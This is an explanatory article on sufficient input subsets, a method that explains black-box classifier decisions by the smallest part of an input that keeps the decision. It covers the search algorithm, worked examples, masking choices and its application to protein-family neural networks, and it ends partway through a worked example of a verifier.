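# Sufficient input subsets: explaining black-box classifiers by the smallest part of an input that fixes the decision, with protein family models as the main application

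## What does it mean for part of an input to be enough for a decision?

A sufficient input subset (SIS) is a small part of an input that is enough for a machine-learning classifier to reach the same decision as on the whole input when everything else is blanked out. The method for finding such subsets is general. Its inventors tried it on text, images and DNA, and a team at Google then applied it at length to neural networks that sort proteins into families.

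*Critiquing protein family classification models using sufficient input subsets*, by Carter, Bileschi and colleagues at Google (2020), includes a test on human haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Given the full amino acid sequence, a network that chooses among nearly 18,000 families correctly assigned the protein to the globins. When the researchers hid all but roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the positions, leaving some scattered along the chain, the network still gave the globin family a probability of at least 0.9. The remaining positions may be the ones that make a protein a globin, which would reflect well on the network, or the network may be deciding on far too little evidence. Sufficiency alone does not show which explanation is right, and much of the debate about the method concerns what else one needs to know.

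Brandon Carter, Jonas Mueller, Siddhartha Jain and David Gifford, all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), introduced the method in *What made you do this?* (2019). They released the paper as a preprint in October 2018 and presented it in April 2019 at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics. Carter and six co-authors applied the method to proteins in a 2019 preprint. The *Journal of Computational Biology* published that study online that December and in print in August 2020.

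### Black boxes and single decisions

A black-box classifier is a model that one uses only through its inputs and outputs. Sometimes nothing else is available, as when a company sells predictions through an online interface and keeps the model's parameters private. In scientific work the parameters are often available, but inspecting them teaches little. In his MIT thesis, *Interpreting black-box models through sufficient input subsets*, Carter attributes this difficulty to the highly nonlinear functions that deep networks usually learn. The Google researchers had trained their networks themselves and could have examined their parameters, but they still used a black-box method. One advantage is that the same procedure works on networks of quite different design.

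A local explanation accounts for a single decision rather than the whole model, such as why a model rejected a particular loan application or assigned a particular sequence to the globins. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) gives the common argument that the boundary between two classes may be arbitrarily complicated across all the data, but is likely to be simple enough near any one data point for a readable explanation. The paper proposes explaining many single decisions first, then merging similar explanations into an account of the whole model.

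Sufficient input subsets are also local, but they do not depend on that assumption about simple boundaries. Researchers find them by running the model itself, rather than a simpler stand-in, on partly blanked copies of one input. A subset that is enough for one haemoglobin sequence may not be enough, or even present, in another, so finding general patterns requires collecting and comparing subsets from many inputs.

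A classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether it relies on quirks of its data. Accuracy is usually measured on examples held out of training, but these normally come from the same collection as the training data, so a quirk of the collection that helps the model in training will also help it in the test. Proteins add another difficulty because they are related by evolution. A random test set will contain some sequences that closely resemble training sequences and others that resemble none, and the average accuracy doesn't show how well the model does on each group.

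Even when the data has no such flaw, two models can perform similarly for different reasons. Carter and colleagues showed this by training a convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron on handwritten digits. The convolutional network builds its output up from small patches of neighbouring pixels, while the perceptron has no built-in preference for neighbours. The two performed about equally well, but when one network was given only the pixels that were enough for the other to recognise a 4, it typically did not reach the same decision. The convolutional network relied on a few connected strokes in a small part of the digit, whereas the perceptron used pixels from all over it.

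A second comparison, on beer reviews, is more telling because a human reader can judge the evidence. Two networks predicted a reviewer's rating of a beer's aroma from the text, and again they performed similarly. For one of them, a convolutional network, "very nice" or just "delicious" could be enough for a positive prediction, though either could equally describe the beer's taste or look. The other, a recurrent network that processes the words in order, relied more on combinations such as "complex aroma". Some of the failure of subsets to transfer between models may come from the blanking itself, since the networks may react differently to an input with most of its content missing. The difference in the subsets' wording is harder to explain this way, and the accuracy figures did not reveal it.

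### Sequences, domains and families

Proteins are chains of amino acids. Living things build them from 20 common kinds, so biologists write a protein as a string over a 20-letter alphabet, with C for cysteine, G for glycine and so on. The order of the amino acids typically determines how the chain folds in three dimensions, and the folded shape strongly influences what the protein does. Amino acids far apart in the string may be next to each other in the folded protein.

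Long proteins often consist of several parts that evolution has reused in different combinations. The European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) calls these parts domains and defines them as distinct functional or structural units that can occur in a variety of biological contexts. It defines a protein family as a group of proteins with a common evolutionary origin, reflected in related functions and similar sequences or structures. The Pfam database groups domains into families. It listed 17,929 families in release 32.0 (October 2018), the release the Google team used, and 24,076 in February 2025.

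Each Pfam family starts from a seed alignment, a curator-checked set of representative sequences written one under another, with gaps where needed so that corresponding positions share a column. Biologists call a position conserved when nearly every row has the same letter in that column, though other columns may vary freely. A position is usually conserved because changes there did harm. For example, a single substitution at an enzyme's active site can stop the enzyme from working, and natural selection tends to remove the organisms that carry it.

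Software builds a profile hidden Markov model, or profile HMM, from the seed alignment. The model gives the probability of each amino acid in each column, and the chances that a sequence has extra letters or lacks some. A program then scores the sequences of a large database against the profile, and any stretch that meets the threshold curators set for that family becomes a member (Paysan-Lafosse, Andreeva and colleagues, 2024, *The Pfam protein families database*).

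Profile HMMs were the standard tool for this job before neural networks, and they are comparatively easy to inspect, because one can see which amino acids score highest in each column. But a profile does not capture dependences between distant positions, such as two amino acids that touch only in the folded protein. *ET-Pfam*, a recent project on predicting Pfam families with neural networks, argues that training each family's profile separately also misses patterns visible only across all families. Coverage is incomplete too, since about half of all amino acid positions in Pfam's reference sequences lay outside any Pfam domain in the February 2025 release.

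A neural network can learn all the families at once. The networks in the protein study trained on about 1.09 million seed sequences, each already cut to a single domain and labelled with one family. Most were 100 to 250 amino acids long. The researchers left out the alignments and supplied only the raw letters, using one-hot encoding. Each position becomes a list of 20 numbers, with a 1 for the amino acid present and 0 for the other 19. A sequence of 144 letters, about the average length in their evaluation, becomes a table of 144 rows and 20 columns.

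### Why biologists ask for the grounds of a label

Laboratory work cannot keep up with sequencing, so computation supplies nearly all the labels in the large databases. The January release of the UniProt Knowledgebase, the main public collection, held 203,130,941 entries, of which expert curators had reviewed 574,627, or about 0.3 per cent (UniProt, 2026). UniProt has since been removing redundant sequences. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026), in *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, counted about 141 million entries that were due to stay. Expasy's *UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot protein knowledgebase release 2026_04 statistics* (2026) gives 576,073 reviewed entries for November, about 0.4 per cent of that smaller total. A reviewed entry does not necessarily rest on an experiment, because curators also evaluate and accept computational predictions.

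Automated systems sort the remaining, unreviewed proteins into families and transfer to them what experiments have established about better-known relatives. Neural networks now do some of this work. Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *UniProt*, report that a Google language model, ProtNLM, had named more than 28 million proteins that UniProt had listed as "uncharacterized". Paysan-Lafosse and colleagues report that Pfam-N, a deep-learning extension of Pfam, increased Pfam's coverage of UniProt by 8.8 per cent.

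A wrong label at this scale can stand for years before anyone tests it. A classifier that has learned a quirk of how curators collected or trimmed their sequences may do well on Pfam's own test data but badly on proteins from a newly sequenced microbe, and its confidence scores may not reveal the failure. An explanation offers a partial check, because biologists can compare it with what they already know about which positions matter in well-studied families.

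Which part of the input a classifier relies on matters more when researchers use the classifier in place of an experiment. For example, they may change a sequence on the computer, one letter at a time, and take a drop in the model's output as a sign that the mutation would damage the protein. The model then has to handle sequences that no test set contains. A network that can identify a family from the two ends of the sequence may be perfectly accurate on natural proteins and still underestimate the effect of a mutation in the middle.

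### Sufficiency in symbols

An input x has features x_1, …, x_p. In a protein, the features are the sequence positions, so p is the length of the sequence and varies between proteins. In a review, the features are the words, and in an image, they are the pixels. Each feature is either present or hidden as a whole, so hiding a position in a protein hides all 20 numbers that encode it.

The model's output for the decision in question is a single number, f(x). The protein networks produce 17,929 probabilities, one for each family, and the researchers generally took f to be the probability of the top-ranked family. The decision counts as made when f(x) ≥ τ. Whoever asks for the explanation chooses the threshold τ, usually by weighing false alarms against missed cases. The protein study used 0.9. In the original paper, Carter and colleagues used 0.7 for digits and, in one comparison on beer reviews,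 0.85. If an input does not reach the threshold, it has no sufficient subset to look for, because there is no decision to explain.

Now let S be any set of features that one wants to keep. The masked input x_S is a copy of x in which the features in S have their original values and a neutral value, the mask, replaces every other feature. For proteins the mask is the letter X, which biologists already use for "any amino acid", and the network receives it as 20 equal entries of 1/20. (Other masks are possible, and the choice can affect the result.) The set S is sufficient for the decision when

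f(x_S) ≥ τ.

By this definition the complete set of features is always sufficient, since keeping everything leaves x unchanged, but that is no use as an explanation. A sufficient input subset must therefore also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside it would still reach the threshold. The search procedure achieves this only approximately. A completely masked input must score below τ, or the decision would require no evidence at all. The Google team checked this for their networks and found that a sequence made up entirely of X gave nearly equal probabilities for all families, with the largest far below 0.9.

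Suppose an input has five positions, with f(x) = 0.98 and τ = 0.9. The output is 0.93 when only positions 2 and 5 are visible, and less than 0.6 when only one of them is, so {2, 5} is a sufficient input subset. If the threshold were 0.95, these two positions would not be enough, and a search would have to keep more. Suppose also that positions 1, 3 and 4 together give 0.91, and that no smaller selection from these three reaches 0.9. They form a second sufficient subset, which shares no positions with the first.

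A sufficient subset therefore need not be necessary. In this example, the decision stands when positions 2 and 5 are hidden, because the other three positions are enough to keep it. Carter and colleagues also found this in a real input, a long and enthusiastic beer review with three separate groups of words, each enough for the network to predict a high rating for aroma. The definition also doesn't cover what happens when the hidden positions hold other amino acids instead of the mask. Positions 2 and 5 give 0.93 when the other three are masked, but if those three held amino acids from another protein, the output could be higher or lower, and it could fall below the threshold.

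## How are sufficient subsets found?

Checking whether a set of features is sufficient takes one run of the model. Finding such a set is harder, because an input with p features has 2^p subsets. A protein domain of 144 positions has about 2 × 10^43, too many to try. Carter and colleagues therefore use a greedy search called backward selection, which starts from the full input and repeatedly masks the feature whose removal leaves the output highest. The subsets it returns are minimal only in a limited sense.

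### Conditions on a collection

An input may contain more than one sufficient subset, so the search returns a SIS collection, a list of subsets S_1, …, S_K, no two of which share a feature. Carter and colleagues want the collection to meet three conditions:

1. Each subset suffices: f(x_S) ≥ τ for every S in the collection.
2. No smaller part of a subset suffices: f(x_T) < τ for every set T that lies inside some S and leaves out at least one of its features.
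3. The remainder does not suffice: f(x_R) < τ, where R contains every feature outside the collection.

The last condition determines when the search stops. The ban on shared features keeps the search feasible and the list short enough to read. Without it, the list could be very long. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves, for a stricter kind of sufficiency, that one input with n features can have on the order of 2^n/√n minimal subsets, which is hundreds of thousands for 20 features. Disjoint collections are much smaller. Most of the beer reviews gave one or two subsets, and Carter and colleagues generally found only one in DNA sequences, using networks that predict whether a particular protein will bind to them.

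Because the subsets in a SIS collection cannot share features, the collection may omit some of an input's sufficient subsets. Suppose a decision needs feature 2 together with either feature 1 or feature 3. Both {1, 2} and {2, 3} are sufficient, but a collection can contain only one of them because both use feature 2.

### Three routines

BackSelect orders the features, FindSIS uses that order to build one subset, and SIScollection repeats both steps until the remaining features no longer support the decision.

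```
BackSelect(f, x, S)
    R = empty stack
    while S is not empty:
        i = the feature in S whose masking leaves the output highest
        remove i from S
        put i on top of R
    return R

FindSIS(f, x, τ, R)
    S = empty set
    while f(x_S) < τ:
        take the top feature off R and add it to S
    return S

SIScollection(f, x, τ)
    S = all features of x
    for k = 1, 2, …:
        R = BackSelect(f, x, S)
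        S_k = FindSIS(f, x, τ, R)
        remove the features of S_k from S
        if f(x_S) < τ: return S_1, …, S_k
```

At each step, BackSelect masks each visible feature in turn, runs the model, and then permanently masks the feature that mattered least. It records the order in a stack R, so the last features masked are on top. FindSIS starts from a fully masked input and restores features from the top of the stack until the output reaches the threshold. SIScollection then sets those features aside and, if the others still support the decision, starts a new sweep over them.

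Carter and colleagues' published pseudocode returns S_1, …, S_(k−1), which leaves out the last subset found. This looks like a slip, and the version above corrects it. The documentation of seqgra, a software package that includes the method, describes a routine that returns the whole collection. Carter and colleagues recommend Google's implementation, which needs only Python and the NumPy library.

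If the completely masked input already reaches the threshold, FindSIS stops before restoring anything and reports no subset. Carter and colleagues accept this, since a model that reaches a decision even on an average input will probably reach it for very many inputs, and it is hard to say which part of any one of them is responsible.

The search could also run forward, starting with no features and adding whichever one raises the output most. This works poorly when features matter only in combination. If a decision needs features 2 and 5 together, and neither has any effect alone, adding either one first doesn't raise the output, so a forward search has no basis for choosing it. A backward search starts with both visible, so masking either one immediately lowers the output.

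### A search by hand

Take a classifier with five features and a threshold of 0.9. Let v_i be 1 if feature i is visible and 0 if it is masked, and let the output be

f = max(0.55 v_1 + 0.40 v_2, 0.50 v_3 + 0.42 v_4).

Feature 5 has no effect. With all features visible, the two sums are 0.95 and 0.92, so the output is 0.95. When several features tie, the search masks the one with the highest index. The first sweep runs as follows.

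| Visible features | Output if the search masks each one | Feature masked | Output left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1: 0.92, 2: 0.92, 3: 0.95, 4: 0.95, 5: 0.95 | 5 | 0.95 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1: 0.92, 2: 0.92, 3: 0.95, 4: 0.95 | 4 | 0.95 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1: 0.50, 2: 0.55, 3: 0.95 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 1, 2 | 1: 0.40, 2: 0.55 | 2 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1: 0 | 1 | 0 |

The stack is now 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 from top to bottom. FindSIS restores feature 1, which gives 0.55, and then feature 2, which gives 0.95. That is above the threshold, so the first subset is {1, 2}.

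Features 3, 4 and 5 remain and together still give 0.92, so SIScollection begins a second sweep. It masks feature 5 first because the output stays at 0.92 without it. Masking feature 4 next would leave 0.50 and masking feature 3 would leave 0.42, so it masks feature 4 second and feature 3 last. FindSIS restores feature 3 and then feature 4, reaches 0.92, and returns {3, 4}. Feature 5 alone gives 0, so the search stops.

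Masking the lowest index first in a tie would have given the same two subsets, but on real images the tie rule can matter. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, ran backward selection on networks that sort small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. For one network, ResNet20, the remaining pixels were concentrated along the bottom edge of the image. Carter and colleagues suspected the tie rule, so they added slight random noise to the outputs to break ties at random and repeated the search on 1,000 images. The remaining pixels then lay closer to the centre. The bottom-edge pattern fits the rule in the seqgra documentation, which masks the first position in a tie first. If a program numbers pixels from the top left, this rule will tend to mask those at the bottom last. The edge pixels were enough for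 the network, but the search had kept them instead of others that would also have been enough.

### What the search guarantees

Carter and colleagues prove two propositions about the output. The first is that masking any single feature of a returned subset loses the decision. This follows from how BackSelect chooses which feature to mask. Suppose FindSIS returns ten features. BackSelect reached this same set during its sweep, tried masking each of the ten, and kept the option with the highest output. That output was below τ, or FindSIS would have stopped at nine features. The other nine outputs were no higher, so all ten were below τ. By the same reasoning, none of the smaller sets that BackSelect tried during the sweep was sufficient.

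This is weaker than the second condition, which rules out every smaller part of the subset, not just those with one feature missing. A classifier with three features, a, b and c, shows the difference. The threshold is again 0.9, and the fully masked input scores well below it.

| Visible features | Output |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.95 |
| a, b | 0.50 |
| a, c | 0.50 |
| b, c | 0.60 |
| a | 0.92 |
| b | 0.30 |
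| c | 0.30 |

Feature a is sufficient alone, but the sweep masks it first because doing so leaves the highest score: b and c together give 0.60, while the other two pairs give only 0.50. After that, the sweep can no longer reach {a}. Restoring b and c does not bring the score back to 0.9, so FindSIS must also restore a, and it returns {a, b, c}. Proposition 1 holds because every pair is below the threshold, but the subset is three times as large as necessary.

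The problem arises because adding either b or c to a lowers the output. If the function were monotone, meaning that revealing a feature could never lower the output, Proposition 1 would be enough to show that no smaller part of the subset reaches τ. Any smaller part lies inside one of the sets with a single feature missing, and the outputs for those sets are all below τ. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) identifies monotonicity as the property that determines whether this kind of greedy deletion reaches a truly minimal set. The paper measures sufficiency by how often the prediction stays the same when random values replace the hidden features. This measure is monotone when averaged over many inputs, so greedy deletion always succeeds in that case, but it is not monotone for single predictions, where greedy deletion can fail.

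Real networks are not monotone either. When Carter and colleagues plotted the output of their recurrent network during backward selection on beer reviews, the first words masked were generally those that counted against the decision. Such words are easy for the search to handle because it masks them early. Features that help in one combination and hurt in another, as b and c do, are harder.

Even a minimal subset may not be the smallest sufficient one. Suppose features a and b together give 0.92, features b, c and d together give 0.95, and the output is the higher of the two, with an incomplete group counting as 0. This function is monotone. The search first masks a, because that leaves the output at 0.95, and it ends with {b, c, d}. This set is minimal because no smaller part of it is sufficient, but {a, b} is also sufficient and has only two features. The search never reports {a, b}, because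 b already belongs to the first subset.

Carter and colleagues describe the goal as finding the subset with the fewest features, but no fast method can be guaranteed to find it for every neural network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that the problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit, when a fixed mask replaces the hidden features and the subset has to preserve the top-ranked class. Approximating the smallest subset is also hard. Returning all n features gives a subset at most n times as large as the smallest, and the paper proves that guaranteeing even a slightly better factor, n^(1−ε) for any fixed ε above zero, is NP-hard. These results concern the worst case and do not show how far the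 greedy search is from the smallest subset on a typical protein or photograph.

By Proposition 2, masking every feature in the collection takes the output below τ. This holds because the search stops only when the remaining features alone give an output below τ. The search must stop eventually, since each round removes at least one feature and the output is below τ when all features are masked. Carter and colleagues conclude that the values responsible for the decision lie somewhere in the collection. But masking much less than the whole collection may be enough to undo a decision. In the five-feature example, masking only features 1 and 3 lowers the output to 0.42.

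### Why the sweep runs to the end

BackSelect continues masking after the output drops below the threshold because the output can recover. In the three-feature table, suppose that b is the feature that gives 0.92 alone, while a gives only 0.30. The sweep still masks a first, and the output falls to 0.60. A search that stopped there would return all three features. The full sweep goes on to mask c, which raises the output to 0.92, and FindSIS later returns {b}.

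Carter and colleagues found such a dip in an MNIST image of a handwritten 9, using a threshold of 0.7. As the sweep masked more pixels, the network's probability for a 9 fell below 0.7, rose above it again, and fell below it for good only near the end. Stopping at the first fall would have given a large subset with a probability of 0.700, while the full sweep gave a much smaller one with a probability of 0.704. They considered the smaller subset's pattern of pixels easier to interpret.

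This is also why FindSIS works from the top of the stack. It starts with the features that were removed last and stops at the first set that reaches the threshold, which is the smallest sufficient set on the path the sweep took. Running the sweep to the end helps only with sets on that path. It would not have found {a} in the original table, because the sweep removed a first.

### Simple models with known answers

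For a few simple kinds of model, we can work out in advance what the search will return. The most familiar is a linear model, such as logistic regression, in which each feature adds a fixed contribution to a score and the output rises with the score. If the mask is the average value and the data are centred so that this average is zero, a masked feature contributes nothing. BackSelect then removes features in order of contribution, starting with the most negative, so features that count against the decision never appear in a subset. The first subset consists of the features with the largest contributions, just enough of them to reach the threshold, and no other set of the same size gives a higher output.

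A feature that can reach the threshold alone does not always form a subset of its own, although Carter and colleagues say it will. Suppose the contributions are 5, 5 and −3, and the score has to reach 4. The search masks the −3, then one of the fives, and returns the other five as the first subset. The remaining features, 5 and −3, add up to only 2, so the search stops, even though the remaining five would be sufficient if the −3 were masked. This happens because the third condition applies to the remainder as a whole. The seqgra documentation states explicitly that if an input is below the threshold, a subset of it that scores higher does not count.

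The five-feature example belongs to a second kind of model, which works like a logical OR. It outputs the highest of several scores, each based on a separate group of features. If each group's score reaches the threshold when the group is complete but falls short when any feature is missing, the search returns each group as its own subset, starting with the highest-scoring. The order depends on score, not size, so a group of ten features can come before a group of two.

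If the output is instead the lowest of the scores, the model works like a logical AND, and every group has to be present. With min in place of max in the five-feature formula, the full input gives 0.92 and masking any of the first four features gives 0.55 or less, so the search returns one subset, {1, 2, 3, 4}. The number of subsets can therefore indicate whether a model treats pieces of evidence as alternatives or requires them together. This is less reliable when subsets overlap, because the search reports only one from each overlapping pair.

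Carter and colleagues also consider a model that compares part of the input with a fixed pattern and gives a higher output the closer the match. If the threshold equals the output on the full input, the search returns the features in that part that match the pattern more closely than the mask's average values do. It leaves out features that match less closely, even though the model uses them.

### What the search costs

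A full sweep over p features takes p + (p − 1) + … + 1 = p(p + 1)/2 runs of the model. FindSIS adds almost no computation, because BackSelect has already computed the output for every set that FindSIS tests. In the five-feature example, the first sweep took 15 runs and the second took 6. Finding k subsets takes O(p²k) runs, so doubling the input length roughly quadruples the work. The runs within one step do not depend on one another, so a graphics processor can do them as a batch. That reduces the number of successive steps to O(pk), though the total computation stays the same.

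For a protein of 144 positions, the first sweep takes 10,440 runs. That is manageable for one sequence, but the whole protein study needed billions. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 1,024 pixels and needs about 525,000 runs. In the overinterpretation study, Carter and colleagues report 30 to 60 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. Bassan, Eliav and Gur, using their own networks and set-up, measured an average of 195 seconds on CIFAR-10, about 4 seconds on handwritten digits and 15 seconds on film reviews. The method is impractical for ImageNet photographs because, at 299 by 299 pixels, each has 89,401 features, and a single subset would take about 4 billion runs.

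A search takes fewer model runs if it doesn't choose the best feature at each step. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* describes a routine that visits each feature once, in any order, and permanently removes it if the remaining features are still sufficient. In the five-feature example, this takes five runs instead of 15. But the result depends on the order, so going from feature 1 to feature 5 leaves {3, 4}, while going from 5 to 1 leaves {1, 2}. The routine also cannot get past a dip like the one in the handwritten 9, because it never accepts a step that takes the output below the threshold. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) describes another way to reduce computation. Its algorithm divides the visible part of an image into a few groups, removes the group that affects the prediction least, and then divides what is left again. But it guarantees only a looser form of minimality, which depends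 on how it divides the image.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid the search by training a network to output a sufficient subset along with each prediction. Producing the subset and prediction takes well under a millisecond per image. The method works only for networks trained this way, so it cannot explain a black box already in use. In their main image experiments, accuracy fell by 4.7 per cent on ImageNet but rose slightly on handwritten digits.

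### Batched Gradient SIS

Carter, Jain and colleagues developed a faster version, Batched Gradient SIS, to search ImageNet photographs. It replaces the trial runs with a gradient, which measures how the output would respond to a very small change in each feature. Let M_i be 0 if pixel i is visible and 1 if it is masked. The network receives pixel i as x_i(1 − M_i), where x_i is its original value, so a fully masked pixel is zero, the average value in their normalised images. The derivative of the output with respect to M_i estimates how much fully masking pixel i would change the output. The decision seems to depend on pixels with large negative derivatives, and can apparently do without those whose derivatives are near or above zero.

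One gradient computation gives these estimates for every pixel at once. The algorithm masks the block of k pixels with the highest estimates, puts it on the stack, and computes a new gradient for the remaining pixels. Finding one subset in an image of p pixels takes about p/k gradient computations. With blocks of 100, an ImageNet photograph needs roughly 900 gradient computations instead of 4 billion runs of the model. Carter and colleagues processed 32 photographs in one to two minutes on ten graphics processors.

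The faster method needs access to the model's internal workings to compute gradients, so it no longer treats the model as a black box. Its estimates can also be wrong, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and masking a pixel completely can have a very different effect if the output does not change linearly. The gradient also treats each pixel separately, so it can miss the joint effect of masking a hundred at once.

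Blocks can also add unnecessary features to a subset and cause the search to miss other subsets. In the five-feature example, with blocks of two and the same tie rule, the first block contains features 5 and 4, neither of which affects the output at that point. Of the remaining three, feature 3 has no effect and feature 2 has less than feature 1, so 3 and 2 form the second block, leaving 1 for last. FindSIS restores feature 1, which gives 0.55, and then the block of 2 and 3, which gives 0.95. It returns {1, 2, 3}, although feature 3 contributes nothing. Features 4 and 5 then give only 0.42, so the search stops. Proposition 1 no longer holds, and the search has missed {3, 4}, which the slower search would have found.

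Every subset the algorithm accepts is sufficient, because it runs the model on the subset and checks that the output reaches the threshold. Carter and colleagues note that the subsets may be larger than those from the full search and may lie elsewhere in the image. On CIFAR-10, the gradient version with single-pixel blocks produced subsets with many pixels near the edges, a different pattern from the original search. The difference must come from the gradient estimates, since blocks of one pixel involve no batching. Both sets of pixels are enough for the network, so a map of where sufficient pixels lie depends partly on the search that found them.

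## How much does sufficiency depend on what replaces the hidden features?

A classifier needs a complete input, so testing a subset requires filling the hidden positions with something. A subset that is sufficient with one filling may not be sufficient with another. Carter and colleagues fill every hidden position with a neutral mask. Other researchers use random values, or require the decision to hold whatever the hidden positions contain. They all call the features they keep "sufficient", but they mean different things by it.

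### Three meanings of "enough"

Let (x_S, z) be an input in which the features in S have their original values and all other features have the values z. A sufficient input subset uses one fixed mask m for z, so the condition is

f(x_S, m) ≥ τ.

This is the earlier definition with the mask written out.

The second meaning draws z at random, for example from the values that each feature usually takes in the data. One can ask for the average output to reach the threshold,

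E_z[f(x_S, z)] ≥ τ,

or for nearly every draw to reach it,

P_z[f(x_S, z) ≥ τ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the share of failures one will tolerate. A high average can hide a few draws with very low outputs, so the two versions may disagree. Estimating either takes many runs, and the answer depends on the distribution of z.

The third meaning allows no exceptions:

f(x_S, z) ≥ τ for every allowed z.

A minimal set with this property is an abductive explanation. Work on these explanations usually drops the threshold and requires only that the top-ranked class stay the same. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) lets each hidden feature take any value in its full range. Other papers allow only small changes from the original input, which makes the guarantee much weaker.

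A made-up protein of four amino acids shows how the meanings differ. Its sequence is CGHC: cysteine, glycine, histidine, cysteine. The family model looks for cysteine at both ends and counts proline at position 2 as evidence against the family. Let c_1 and c_4 be the encoded entries for cysteine at positions 1 and 4, let p_2 be the entry for proline at position 2, and let

f = 0.50 c_1 + 0.45 c_4 − 0.60 p_2,

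with 0 in place of any negative result. The threshold is 0.9. The table gives the output when positions 1 and 4 keep their cysteines.

| Content of positions 2 and 3 | Output |
|---|---|
| Original amino acids | 0.95 |
| Mask X, with 1/20 for each amino acid | 0.92 |
| Random, all 20 amino acids equally likely | 0.92 on average |
| Proline at position 2, anything at position 3 | 0.35 |

With the X mask, {1, 4} is a sufficient input subset, and it also passes the test on average. One random draw in 20 puts proline at position 2, so the set passes the high-probability test if δ is 0.05 but fails if δ is 0.01. It fails the third test. The abductive explanation is {1, 2, 4}, because keeping the glycine at position 2 rules out proline, and position 3 has no effect.

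The mask and the random average agree here because the output is linear over these values, so the output at the average input equals the average output. Networks are not linear, so the two can differ. If proline counted against the family only when its entry exceeded 0.5, the mask would give 0.95, while the random average would still be 0.92.

A subset that passes for every allowed value of the hidden features also passes for random draws from those values. It might not pass with the mask, X, because the guarantee covers only real amino acids. X is a blend of 20 amino acids and appears in no real protein.

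For proteins, the third condition may also be too strict. If 20 positions of a 144-position domain stay visible, there are about 2 × 10^161 ways to fill the other 124. Some of these contain most of a domain from another family, and an accurate classifier should change its answer for those sequences. An abductive explanation over the full range could therefore have to include a large part of the sequence, even for a network that has learned the right biology.

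### Mean values, zeros and random words

Carter and colleagues prefer the mean because it takes little computation and gives the same result every time, whereas random filling requires repeated runs. They also used their recurrent network for beer aroma to test whether the choice matters. They replaced a random word in a random training review with either the average of all the network's word embeddings or a word drawn at random according to how often each word occurs. An embedding is the list of 100 numbers that represents a word inside the network.

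Across 10,000 such replacements, the mean embedding changed the predicted rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, by an average of −0.00070, with a standard deviation of 0.013. For random words, the average was −0.00074 and the standard deviation was 0.018. Carter and colleagues also tried a row of zeros, the embedding that the network uses for padding, and deleting the word. All three disturbed the predictions more, which they took as a sign that these replacements carry more information than the mean. In an unprocessed image, zero usually means black, which a network can treat as evidence like any other colour, so zero is not inherently neutral.

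This supports the mean as a replacement for one word, but the method hides nearly all of them. The subsets for aroma contained a median of 3.9 per cent of the review, so about 96 per cent of a typical test input was masked. Masking a single word outside the subsets changed the prediction by a median of about 0.000015, so masking a randomly chosen word would probably have little effect with any reasonable replacement. Two similar averages also don't show that the replacements agree word by word. A more relevant test would compare mean and random filling on reviews that are already more than 90 per cent hidden.

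To hide a DNA base, Carter and colleagues replaced it with a value of 0.25 for each of the four bases. Biologists already represent an unreadable base this way, with the letter N, and the values were close to the mean because the four bases were about equally common in the data. The Google team used X in a similar way for proteins, but X is a convention rather than an average because amino acids are not equally common. Leucine fills nearly a tenth of the positions in known proteins, and tryptophan only about a hundredth.

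The model gives nearly equal probabilities to the families when a sequence consists entirely of X, so the mask alone does not favour any family. That check doesn't cover X mixed with 20 real amino acids, the kind of input every sufficient subset produces. Masking also removes evidence for competing families. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, modest evidence for the globins could be enough for a confident prediction once nothing visible favours another family.

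### Inputs unlike the training data

A heavily masked input resembles nothing in the training data. Training a network on whole reviews and whole proteins does little to constrain its output for a few letters scattered among blanks. A confident prediction on such an input may be an accident of how the network extrapolates, and may have little to do with how it classified the original. The DNA networks are a clear example, because Carter and colleagues removed every sequence containing N before training and then used N as the mask.

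One can reply that sufficiency is a property of the network, whatever its input looks like. The protein network does give the globin family a probability of at least 0.9 from those few positions, which matters to anyone planning to use it on damaged or partial sequences. This supports the result itself, but it does not justify treating the subset as the reason for the original decision.

Outside evidence can help rule out accidents of extrapolation. In the DNA experiments, the subsets resembled binding patterns that biologists already knew, although the search had no access to those patterns. Such an accident would be unlikely to reproduce them. For photographs, Carter, Jain and colleagues trained new networks on masked images so that masked inputs would be familiar.

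Another response is to avoid the mask. Scrambler networks, which learn what to hide in biological sequences, fill the hidden positions by sampling. Finnegan and Song (2017), in *Maximum entropy methods for extracting the learned features of deep neural networks*, had already gone further and sampled whole DNA sequences. They start from one sequence, x_0, and give every other sequence x of the same length a probability proportional to

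q(x) · exp(−β d(x_0, x)).

Here q reflects how common each base is in the genome, and d measures how differently the network's last hidden layer responds to the two sequences. A larger β keeps the samples closer to x_0 in that layer. A position that takes all four bases at their usual rates across the samples probably matters little to the network, whereas the network depends on a position that nearly always has the same base.

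Every sample consists of real bases, with no artificial symbols. But the method needs access to a hidden layer, which a black-box method doesn't have, and it finds what stays constant among sequences that the network treats alike, rather than a small set that is enough by itself. Sampling also doesn't fully remove the objection, because a protein with 124 independently drawn amino acids is still very unlike anything evolution has produced, even though it contains only real letters.

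### Checking every value

No one can run a network on every possible filling, so abductive explanations rely on a verifier. This program takes a network and a range for each input, then tries to prove that the predicted class stays the same throughout those ranges or to find a counterexample. Testing a subset means fixing its features at their original values and letting the others vary.

Gomes and colleagues begin with a quick check based on intervals. A small network from their paper shows how it works. It has two inputs, x_1 between 0 and 0.7 and x_2 between 0.2 and 0.5, and two hidden units:

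h_1 = max(0, x_1 + x_2) and h_2 = max(0, x_1 − x_2).

The score for class A is h_1 + h_2, and the score for class B is h_1 − h_2. For the input (0.7, 0.2), A scores 1.4 and B scores 0.4, so the network predicts A.

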